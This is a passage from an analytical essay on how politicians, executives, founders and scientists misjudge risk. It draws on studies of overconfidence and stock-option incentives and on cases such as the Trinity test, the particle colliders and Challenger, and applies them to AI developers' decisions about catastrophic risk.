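A more direct method is to give powerful people the same choices as everybody else. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) did this with members of the Dutch parliament, using standard gambles for real money and invented political decisions. The politicians departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports a similar result from an experiment in which politicians were less risk-averse than students when they stood to gain and less inclined to gamble when they stood to lose.

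Linde and Vis also found that the politicians' reference point depended more on votes than on policy. They judged an outcome as a gain or a loss mostly by its effect on their support. A developer who reasoned the same way would judge a delay mostly by how much it reduced the company's lead, even if the company's stated purpose is to make AI safe.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to common errors as other people. The politicians were more likely than others to stick with a failing project because they had already invested in it, and the wording of a choice strongly affected how much risk they took. The first error could matter for companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

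The test of wording is unusually close to a developer's decision because it involves other people's lives. In the version that Sheffer and Loewen (2019) reproduce, from a study of 139 members of parliament, 400 people will certainly die under one program. Under the other, there is about a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 people do. Both programs lead to 400 deaths on average. The first can also be described as saving 200 people, which makes the same outcome sound like a gain that one would rather not gamble away. A developer can likewise describe a pause in terms of lives lost to diseases that AI might have cured, or lives kept safe from a catastrophe, and the wording may influence even an experienced decision maker.

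Across many experiments, elites and ordinary people look more alike than different. Joshua Kertzer combined experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and the public, and found that the two groups responded significantly differently in 19 of 162 comparisons. At the usual 5% standard, about eight such differences would appear by chance even if the groups were identical. The finding held up in many of the checks in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022). It doesn't prove that the groups are the same, since researchers can rarely recruit many politicians and a small sample easily misses a modest difference. *In a League of Their Own*, which compares Dutch local politicians with students, also concludes that politicians mostly judge and decide like other people but differ in specific circumstances.

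Business executives who know the odds can be very cautious. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* describes a survey that asked 1,500 executives from 90 countries about a hypothetical investment. The possible gain was at least three times the possible loss, so the investment was worth making on average even with a 75% chance of a loss. Most executives refused to accept those odds, and they were just as cautious about small investments as about large ones. McKinsey sells advice to companies and argues that they take too few risks, but the result fits what prospect theory predicts when a loss is possible.

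Some of that caution may come from the executives' own position, since a manager who could be fired for a bad investment has a reason to refuse a gamble that would be good for the shareholders. Founders who control most of the votes have less reason to fear being fired. None of these tasks offered a private gain for exposing other people to danger, so they provide little evidence about whose losses powerful people would take into account.

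### How success selects for risk-taking

Even if power doesn't change people much, the most successful people may have been unusually bold from the start. MacCrimmon and Wehrung's *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives* (1990) compared more than 500 senior executives on 13 measures of risk-taking. The most successful executives took the most risk, and the most mature were the most risk-averse. *Managerial risk-taking*, a study in Madras, found no significant difference between managers, business students and other employees. Both results could be true if boldness matters little for becoming a manager but a lot for reaching the very top.

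This can happen even if bold people don't have better judgment. If 500 entrepreneurs each stake everything on one idea with a 10% chance of spectacular success, and another 500 play safe and have a 1% chance, about 50 of the gamblers and 5 of the cautious ones would succeed spectacularly. Gamblers would then make up 91% of the people at the top. The 450 gamblers who failed wouldn't be running large companies, so interviews with powerful people would leave them out.

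The founders of leading AI companies were selected in this way, which is a better reason to expect them to be bold than any experiment on feelings of power. Each of the 50 lucky gamblers also remembers a bet that others thought foolish and that succeeded. Someone like this could easily conclude that they are good at judging risks, although in this example all 50 had the same 10% chance as the 450 who failed.

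## What company records show about chief executives

Company records come closer than interviews or laboratory tasks to showing what executives do when their own careers and fortunes depend on the outcome. Public companies in the United States publish their top executives' pay and shareholdings, so researchers can compare these with how much the companies borrowed and invested and how much their share prices fluctuated. The main difficulty is that chief executives don't end up at companies by chance. If a bold person runs a volatile company, that person may have made it volatile, or the board may have wanted someone bold for an already volatile business.

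### Overconfidence and stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Executives already depend on the company for their salary and reputation, so once an option is valuable, most would be wise to cash it in and invest the money elsewhere. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate treated a failure to do this as a sign of overconfidence. They usually classified a chief executive as overconfident if they kept an option until its final year even though the shares were worth at least 40% more than the option's fixed price.

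Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994 in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005). They found that overconfident chief executives' investments depended unusually heavily on how much cash their companies had. A likely reason is that these executives thought investors undervalued their companies, so they disliked raising money from outside. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), the odds that an overconfident executive would buy another company were 65% higher than for other executives. When a deal became public, the buyer's share price fell by about 0.9% if its chief executive was overconfident, and by 0.1% otherwise.

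Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, point out that executives may hold options for reasons other than overconfidence. They may want to postpone a tax bill, know that the shares are undervalued, or work for a board that forbids them to sell. To test holding options as a measure of overconfidence, Kaplan and colleagues used personality assessments of 67 people who later ran public companies, each based on a four-hour interview. Only nine counted as overconfident by this measure, a very small group. These nine had scored lower than the others on listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill, which fits what psychologists know about overconfident people. But they also had less general ability, which may explain some of their bad decisions.

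The measure would work badly for AI founders because they may keep their shares to keep their votes. But if overconfident AI executives resemble those nine in other ways, a safety team will have trouble changing their minds.

Overconfidence also has benefits. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2010) compared companies between 1993 and 2003, using the option measure of overconfidence and another based on press coverage. Companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile returns and invested more in innovation. They also got more patents, and more citations to those patents, for the same research spending. Their sales and profitability were no lower.

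The advantage in innovation appeared only in innovative industries. Such industries may attract confident people who would have done well anyway, but even then investors in an AI company have a reason to want a confident person in charge. Patents and profits don't measure harm to outsiders, so a trait that benefits shareholders could still be bad for everyone else.

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, avoid the word "overconfidence" because, they argue, nobody can call an executive's confidence excessive without knowing the true odds of the decision. Even if most acquisitions lose money, a given one might be a good idea. The objection is especially strong for AI, since nobody knows the true chance of catastrophe.

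### Forecasts that leave too little room for surprises

Repeated forecasts avoid this objection because researchers can check them against what happened. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010) analyzed 13,346 forecasts of the American stock market, mostly by chief financial officers, from 2001 to 2011. Each forecaster gave a low return that they thought the market had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high return that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time.

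Psychologists call this miscalibration, which means being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. It differs from optimism. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extends the survey to later years. The average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, but the finance chiefs acted as if returns had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 5.5 percentage points, when the actual figure was 17.1.

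Such an error matters most for extreme events. If returns follow a bell curve around 5%, the two standard deviations imply very different chances of a bad year:

| Market return over the next year | Chance implied by the finance chiefs' ranges | Chance implied by actual returns |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than −10% | 0.3% | 19% |
| Worse than −20% | 0.0003% | 7% |

Someone who underestimates the spread by a factor of three therefore underestimates the chance of a 10% fall by a factor of about 60. The experiments on feelings of power gave no reason to expect errors this large, but a person whose forecasts are too narrow can make them without being optimistic. However, the finance chiefs never stated the probabilities in the table, and some may have given a narrow range for ordinary years while believing that a crash was quite possible.

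Bad luck explains part of the result, because the period included the crash of 2008. None of the 280 finance chiefs surveyed early that year gave a range that included the return that followed. But even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of returns fell inside the ranges. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Ben-David and colleagues asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it annually, and 54% of respondents came within a year of the right answer, 20. Those who did worse on this question were no more miscalibrated than the others. Usually only 5% to 8% of those invited answered the survey, but the researchers found no sign that miscalibrated people were more likely to reply.

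The finance chiefs were just as certain about their own companies' projects. They expected returns on those projects to vary by 5.3 percentage points, while the return on capital of public companies had varied by 36.5. Those who gave the narrowest ranges for the stock market also tended to give the narrowest ranges for their own projects, and their companies seemed to invest and borrow more. Investment rose after a miscalibrated finance chief joined a company, but Ben-David and colleagues couldn't establish that the hire caused the increase.

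Finance chiefs may differ from chief executives. Kaplan and colleagues describe earlier work in which candidates for finance chief were more analytical and attentive to detail than candidates for chief executive, so there is little reason to expect chief executives to do better. Ben-David and colleagues cite a survey in which Japanese chief executives had the same hit rate as finance chiefs, 36%.

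Finance chiefs learned surprisingly little from experience, even though the stock market gives forecasters a clear result every year. Boutros and colleagues found that when the market's result landed outside a finance chief's range, the next range was only 2 percentage points wider on average. The first miss widened it by 3 points, but by the ninth miss the range no longer widened. Those who started most miscalibrated learned least. Developers judging the risk of extinction never get a clear result to learn from.

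### Pay that rewards the upside

An executive with an option to buy shares at $100 gains $50 a share if the price rises to $150, and nothing if it stays at $100 or falls to $50. A shareholder loses half their money if the price falls to $50. Like limited liability, the option protects its holder from the loss, so it should encourage gambles.

Sanders and Hambrick (2007), in *Swinging for the fences*, studied 950 American companies. They measured options as a share of the chief executive's pay over three years, then looked at the company's investments in the fourth year and its performance in the fifth. Companies where options made up more of the pay invested more and had more extreme results. According to an article by BYU, the university where Sanders worked, 10.1% of the companies that paid at least half in options had big shareholder losses and 6.8% had big gains. Where options made up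 20% or less of the pay, extreme gains were more common than extreme losses. Results were also less lopsided at companies whose chief executives owned a lot of shares, which lose value when the company does badly.

A company may pay in options because it has risky opportunities and wants its chief executive to take them, in which case the risk explains the pay. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, used the timing of option increases to separate this from the effect of pay on risk. Some boards fix the value of the yearly option grant for about two years and then raise it in one step. The length of an executive's last cycle predicts when the next increase is due, and this date is unrelated to whether the company needs more risk then. They found that a 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%.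 A second method, which used increases in option value caused by market-wide rises, gave similar results.

So options do seem to cause risk-taking, but most of the extra volatility came from borrowing, and the effect on investment was small and mostly insignificant. Extra debt endangers shareholders and lenders without making any product more dangerous. Some evidence suggested a larger effect in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to change a company's risk.

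Other evidence is less clear. In 2005, a new accounting rule made stock options less attractive to companies, and many granted fewer. *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) found little evidence that companies then took less risk. Shue and Townsend object that many companies replaced the options with shares, some of which paid out only above a performance target and so worked much like options.

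The effect may also reverse as an executive gets rich, because someone whose fortune in options depends on the share price may start protecting it. *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs*, an article in *Chief Executive* magazine, describes a study that separated options' possible future gains from the gains executives had already built up. A large increase in possible gains went with 33% more risk-taking, while a similarly large increase in existing gains, from $13.5 million to $42.5 million, went with 18% less.

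These results suggest that AI company founders who are already very rich would be cautious about the share price, and that recent arrivals whose options have not yet gained value would take more risk with it. The study can't show whether either group would be careful about harm to other people.

### Narcissism and praise

A chief executive's personality may matter in cases where pay doesn't. In *It's all about me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Executives are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about their own narcissism, so the researchers used four indirect signs of it: how prominent the executive's photograph was in the annual report, how prominently they featured in press releases, how often they said "I" or "me" in interviews, and how much more they earned than the company's second-highest-paid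 executive.

The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had bigger wins and bigger losses. On average, their companies performed neither better nor worse than the others. These swings would matter little to an investor who owns shares in many companies, because the wins and losses cancel out. But the rest of the world would be worse off if it suffered some of the losses while shareholders kept the wins.

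The signs may have other explanations. A publicity department may have chosen a large photograph, and a large gap in pay may show power rather than vanity. Fast-changing companies may also choose flamboyant leaders. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (2024) nevertheless credits *It's all about me* with starting a large body of research on the subject.

In a 2011 paper, Chatterjee and Hambrick studied what makes executives bolder. They examined spending on acquisitions, research and equipment by 152 chief executives in the computer industry, and the prices that 131 chief executives paid for other companies. They expected good results and public praise to encourage risk-taking, and poor results to discourage it. Company results and praise did generally influence executives. Highly narcissistic executives responded much less than others to their company's recent performance, but media praise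 and awards made them especially bold.

Prospect theory suggests nearly the opposite about performance, since it predicts that people who are losing will gamble to catch up. Chatterjee and Hambrick think the difference depends on whether people believe they are playing a game of luck or of skill. People who credit success to their own ability will bet more after a win. AI executives probably see their work as a game of skill, so a leading company with admiring press coverage might take more risk than one that has just had a failure. The worry about developers who have fallen behind rests mainly on prospect theory, and it is no reason to assume that the leaders are safe.

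### Chief executives who lived through disasters

Some attitudes to risk may go back to childhood. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, matched chief executives' birthplaces with records of natural disasters there while they were growing up. Those who had experienced fatal disasters without extremely bad consequences ran riskier companies, with more debt, less cash in reserve and more acquisitions, while those who had seen extreme harm ran safer ones.

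The companies were in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. *Building the Risk-Loving CEO*, an article from the Lundquist College of Business, where Bhagwat taught, describes the mild disasters as those that killed no more than one person and caused less than $10,000 of damage. An earlier version of *What doesn’t kill you will only make you more risk-loving* suggests that such events made future executives less sensitive to risk. A child who sees a storm do little harm may learn that people can survive storms.

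A chief executive's birthplace is only a rough guide to what they saw as a child, and places with many disasters differ from others in wealth and many other ways. Boards may also pick people whose attitudes already suit the company. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2016), in *What Doesn’t Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving*, advise boards to consider candidates' early experiences when judging whether they suit the company's needs. If boards already sense these attitudes in interviews, the link between childhood disasters and company risk-taking would partly reflect who gets hired.

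Still, the pattern suggests that experiencing danger doesn't always make people careful. If it holds for adults and for AI, a series of incidents with little lasting harm could make executives bolder. Caution was associated with experiencing extreme harm, and no AI executive has seen an AI system cause comparable harm.

### Bankers who lost their own money

The financial crisis of 2008 helps distinguish bad incentives from mistaken beliefs. If bankers knew their mortgage investments were dangerous but made them anyway because their pay rewarded it, they would probably have protected their own money.

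Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied the chief executives of 95 American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011). In 2006, the typical chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times a year's pay. Banks whose chief executives' interests were most closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis than other banks, and perhaps did worse. The chief executives didn't sell their shares ahead of the crash, and they lost at least $30 million each on average, although the typical loss was much smaller. This suggests that they hadn't seen the crash coming.

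But shareholders can gain from risks that fall on lenders and taxpayers, so an executive who thinks like a shareholder may still have bad incentives. Another reply is that many bankers had already taken out a fortune. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that, through bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives took out about $1 billion at Lehman Brothers and about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns, both of which collapsed in 2008.

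Suppose a risky strategy pays a banker an extra $20 million a year in cash but has a 10% chance each year of wiping out the banker's $100 million in shares. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a selfish banker who knows the odds will still choose the strategy. If the crash comes in the eighth year, the banker loses the $100 million and may seem to have been too optimistic, but has already collected an extra $140 million over the previous seven years.

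Home purchases are a better test because bankers make them without a board or bonus plan involved. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong compared the home purchases of 400 managers in securitization, the business of turning mortgages into investments for sale, with those of 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who had no special knowledge of housing. If the managers had known that prices were about to collapse, they should have sold homes or at least avoided buying more. Instead, many bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones during the boom, and their housing investments did worse than those of the other two groups.

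Large bonuses could explain some of these purchases, but not why anyone who expected a crash would buy before prices fell. Most of the managers were in the middle ranks, so their purchases are weak evidence of what chief executives believed. They do show that people can be close to a danger and know its technical details without seeing it. Incentives may also have contributed to the mistake, because people believe in a product more easily when their bonuses depend on selling it.

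The reply about earlier pay applies to AI incidents that ruin a company but leave its executives alive and rich. It is weaker for extinction, because the executives would die too and their wealth would be no use to them. So if an AI company's executives take a large risk of extinction, mistaken belief is a more likely explanation than it was for the bankers, unless they think rivals would create the same risk without them.

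### Who becomes a successful founder

Founders still lead several of the most important AI companies, but most of the research above covers hired managers. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners. Eighty-one percent put their chances of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% said they were certain to succeed. They were much less hopeful about other businesses like theirs. Poorly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones, which makes it hard to believe their confidence was well founded. However, the owners answered after committing themselves, and people often talk up a decision they can no longer easily reverse.

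Direct comparisons suggest that founders are more overconfident than hired managers. Lowell Busenitz and Jay Barney (1997) found this when they asked 124 founders and 95 managers at large organizations factual questions and how sure they were of each answer. Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen (2017) found that among S&P 1500 companies, chief executives who had founded their company spoke more optimistically and more often issued profit forecasts that turned out too high. Founders have a motive to sound optimistic, since they need to attract investors and staff, but that doesn't easily explain why they also held on to their stock options longer.

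The most successful of these people then tend to be the boldest, as with the 500 gamblers in the earlier example. Ben-David and colleagues cite a model by Goel and Thakor in which the same happens with overconfident managers. The management scholar Jerker Denrell has argued that extreme success can even be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), he and Christina Fang analyzed economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. The economists who most often predicted extreme events correctly had worse records overall, because people who make many extreme predictions will sometimes be right.

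Suppose 1,000 careful founders have good judgment, with an average result of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. Another 1,000 have worse judgment but take bigger risks, with an average result of 0 and a standard deviation of 30. If results follow a bell curve, the numbers look like this:

| Result | Careful founders | Bold founders |
|---|---|---|
| Between 10 and 20 | 341 | 117 |
| Above 40 | 1 | 91 |

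In this example, moderate success is a sign of good judgment, while spectacular success almost always indicates boldness. The example assumes that boldness goes with worse judgment, though great founders may well be both bold and skilled. Even so, an AI founder's past success is weak evidence that they can judge a small chance of catastrophe, which is a different skill from building a company.

### Risk to the company and risk to the world

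Debt, acquisitions and volatile share prices mostly endanger the company and its investors, whereas a catastrophe would endanger everyone. A decision can easily reduce one danger while increasing the other. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of going bankrupt if it delays its next model and a 10% chance if it releases the model now, but releasing it now raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3%. A chief executive who wants above all to protect the company will release the model, tripling the chance of catastrophe, and would still count as cautious by most of the measures in these studies.

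Findings about what executives believe probably apply to catastrophic risks better than findings about what they want. A person who is too certain about the stock market and their own projects may well be too certain about a model's safety. Pay and personal wealth are less reliable guides to how executives will treat these risks because, as with limited liability, an executive's financial loss stops growing once the company is ruined.

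Companies whose chief executives had more stock options recalled more products, according to research by Adam Wowak and colleagues described in Fortune (2015). The link was strongest for chief executives who were new to the job. The researchers attribute it to options rewarding speed and aggression, which makes executives less thorough and lets through mistakes in design, production or distribution. Wowak adds that options aren't always to blame for a recall. A recall also requires a company to find a fault and admit it, so a company with few recalls may have safer products or may just be worse at admitting faults.

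## Earlier cases of experts facing a small chance of disaster

Some scientists and engineers have faced decisions similar to an AI developer's. After working for years toward something they valued, they had to judge a small chance that it would kill a crew, or even everyone on Earth. Physicists faced this choice before they tested the first atomic bomb and before they switched on two particle colliders. NASA faced it before every space shuttle launch, and biologists have recently faced it over bacteria that nobody can build yet.

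### The first atomic bomb test

The first test of an atomic bomb, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico in July 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had warned that the heat of such a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat and cause more fusion, possibly until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicists building the bomb also had to judge this danger. Success would give their country a powerful weapon in a world war and vindicate years of their work.

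Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that nitrogen fusion would lose heat faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out. They wrote up their analysis in 1946, after the test, but physicists on the project had worked on the problem since 1942. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their argument convincing but notes that they admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. He also notes that they wanted further work because the argument had no satisfactory basis in experiments. They gave no figure for the chance of disaster.

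The best-known figure comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped run the atomic bomb project. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated chance turned out to be slightly lower.

Kent can't see how anyone could have calculated Compton's figure. In 2000, through an intermediary, he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the bomb at Los Alamos. Bethe called the figure "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In his view, the conditions for a runaway reaction could not arise, so the analysis gave no basis for any probability.

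Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton never corrected Buck's account. But Compton died only three years after the interview, and the limit is hard to reconcile with his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, in which he wrote that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity.

If Compton did set this limit, it was not obviously reckless for someone who counted only the people then alive. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so a chance of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war was killing every week. If he had also counted future generations, using Bostrom's figure of 10^16 people, the expected toll would have been 30 billion.

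Before the Trinity nuclear test, scientists with strong reasons to go ahead still checked whether it could cause human extinction. Their calculation supported going ahead, so the case doesn't show whether they would have called off the test otherwise.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might destroy the Earth. It was going to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. If a negatively charged strangelet could form and survive, it might attract ordinary nuclei and turn them into more strange matter, until it had converted the whole planet.

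The laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), one of them, Frank Wilczek, had accidentally started much of the worry by discussing strangelets in a magazine, although he called a disaster "not plausible". Another, Wit Busza, led one of the collider's planned experiments. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, so Brookhaven also faced mild race pressure.

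The four physicists concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established laws of physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and they saw no reason to delay the collider. They also argued that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A group at CERN argued that if natural collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and make them explode. The number of exploding stars we observe therefore puts an upper limit on how often this can happen.

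Such arguments give an upper bound, the highest chance of catastrophe that the evidence still allows. The true chance may well be zero. Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about six billion, to show how much danger they left open:

| Bound | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven review, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
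| Brookhaven review, revised, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Brookhaven review, revised, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the four physicists wrote that even the bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and said that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. The CERN group claimed that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, but at a risk of 1 in 50 million per ten-year run, running it that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The group's leader, Álvaro de Rújula, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

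These physicists weighed probabilities badly, though they could calculate them well. Their mistake resembles the habit of rounding a small chance down to zero. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would be reassuring if the risk were a broken detector, and they apparently judged it the same way when the planet was at stake.

Kent asked what limit would match the rules for other hazards. British policy on nuclear waste did not accept more than a one-in-a-million risk per year of killing about five people. Killing six billion is roughly a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit for a catastrophe is about 10^-15 a year, and far lower if future generations count. Critics can reply that this ignores the benefits of the research. Kent partly agreed, but pointed out that the laboratory had called the risk negligible rather than arguing that the knowledge was worth the risk. He also doubted that any government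 would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people.

Kent objected mainly to the procedure. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), found gaps in the empirical bounds but did not undermine the theoretical arguments for safety. But he understood that the US government had authorized the experiments partly because of the original review, and as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again after the physicists revised that review. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable risks well before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the answer.

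The next debate was about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and this time the main fear was that it would create black holes. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found no cause for concern. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that John Ellis, one of the physicists who wrote it, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". According to *The Black Hole Case*, Ellis also talked of ending the argument by getting the LHC working. Somebody who is sure of the physics may reasonably feel this way, but his remarks suggest the review was never likely to delay the machine. Both colliders have since run for years without harm.

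### When the safety argument may be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, another of the LHC reviewers, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^-40. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a number like this at face value. A calculation gives the chance of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the actual chance, one has to include the possibility of a flaw:

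P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-6

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the result would still be about one in a million.

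Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a scientific paper is not a pessimistic assumption. Nuclear physicists made such a mistake in 1954 when they tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

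The safety case for RHIC also had a flaw. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such collisions are safe, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but by then RHIC had been running for five years. The CERN group's argument about stars needed around 30 steps. Even if each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the bound of 1 in 50 million.

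The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that if the LHC's safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, that chance of catastrophe would have to be below 0.15% to keep the expected deaths under 1,000. They think it would be overly bold to assume it is that low without further argument.

A physicist could answer that a mistake in a safety proof doesn't create danger. A strangelet disaster requires strange matter to be stable, negative strangelets to be possible, and the collider to be able to produce them. If each of these had a 1% chance after a flaw came to light, multiplying them would give a one-in-a-million chance of all three. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the total risk from flaws would be back to one in a billion. But a single error in the theory could make all three conditions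 more likely at once, so multiplying their chances may give far too low a figure.

Several separate arguments give more assurance than a single precise one. The main analysis of black holes at the LHC first argued that they would evaporate almost immediately. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and black holes from cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they could lose their charge, the survival of old, dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

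AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists because they have no well-tested theory of how their systems behave. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed and the chance of catastrophe is really 2%. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000. When a developer reports a very small probability, it therefore helps to know how likely the analysis is to be wrong.

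### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather, letting hot gas leak through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

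The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was much closer than the estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The 24 safe flights before the first loss could not have settled the disagreement, because the chance of that many safe flights was 79% at a risk of 1 in 100 and almost 100% at 1 in 100,000. The loss of the 25th flight was much stronger evidence, since it was 1,000 times as likely if the engineers were right.

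Feynman also looked at the record of almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which about 1 in 25 had failed. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more realistic for mature designs, and perhaps somewhat below 1 in 100 with great care. NASA's managers therefore had access to a record that contradicted their figure, whereas AI developers have no such record for catastrophes.

The managers gained from a low estimate of the risk because NASA needed Congress to keep paying for the shuttle. Feynman suggested that they may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure this funding, or may have sincerely believed their estimate because they hardly communicated with their engineers. Motherboard also quotes his view that NASA officials had "fooled themselves" by treating damage to the O-rings as a sign of resilience.

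In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. They first found it after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but after analyzing it they decided that the joint would still seal and accepted the risk as normal. When they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. By her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, but years of schedule pressure had shaped what they considered acceptable.

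NASA even cited damage to the O-rings as evidence of a safety margin. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign of something nobody understood. It was also unpredictable and could easily be worse next time.

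The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. The engineers had worrying observations but couldn't prove that the cold would make a booster joint fail. Earlier successes had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe.

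This case most resembles a developer's series of releases. NASA had a commercial and political timetable, years of apparent success, and experts whose estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 1,000. One important difference is that the shuttle's managers could learn from the accident. They stopped flights for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint. Still, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 because foam broke off the fuel tank, which had happened repeatedly on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle.

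### Near misses in the laboratory

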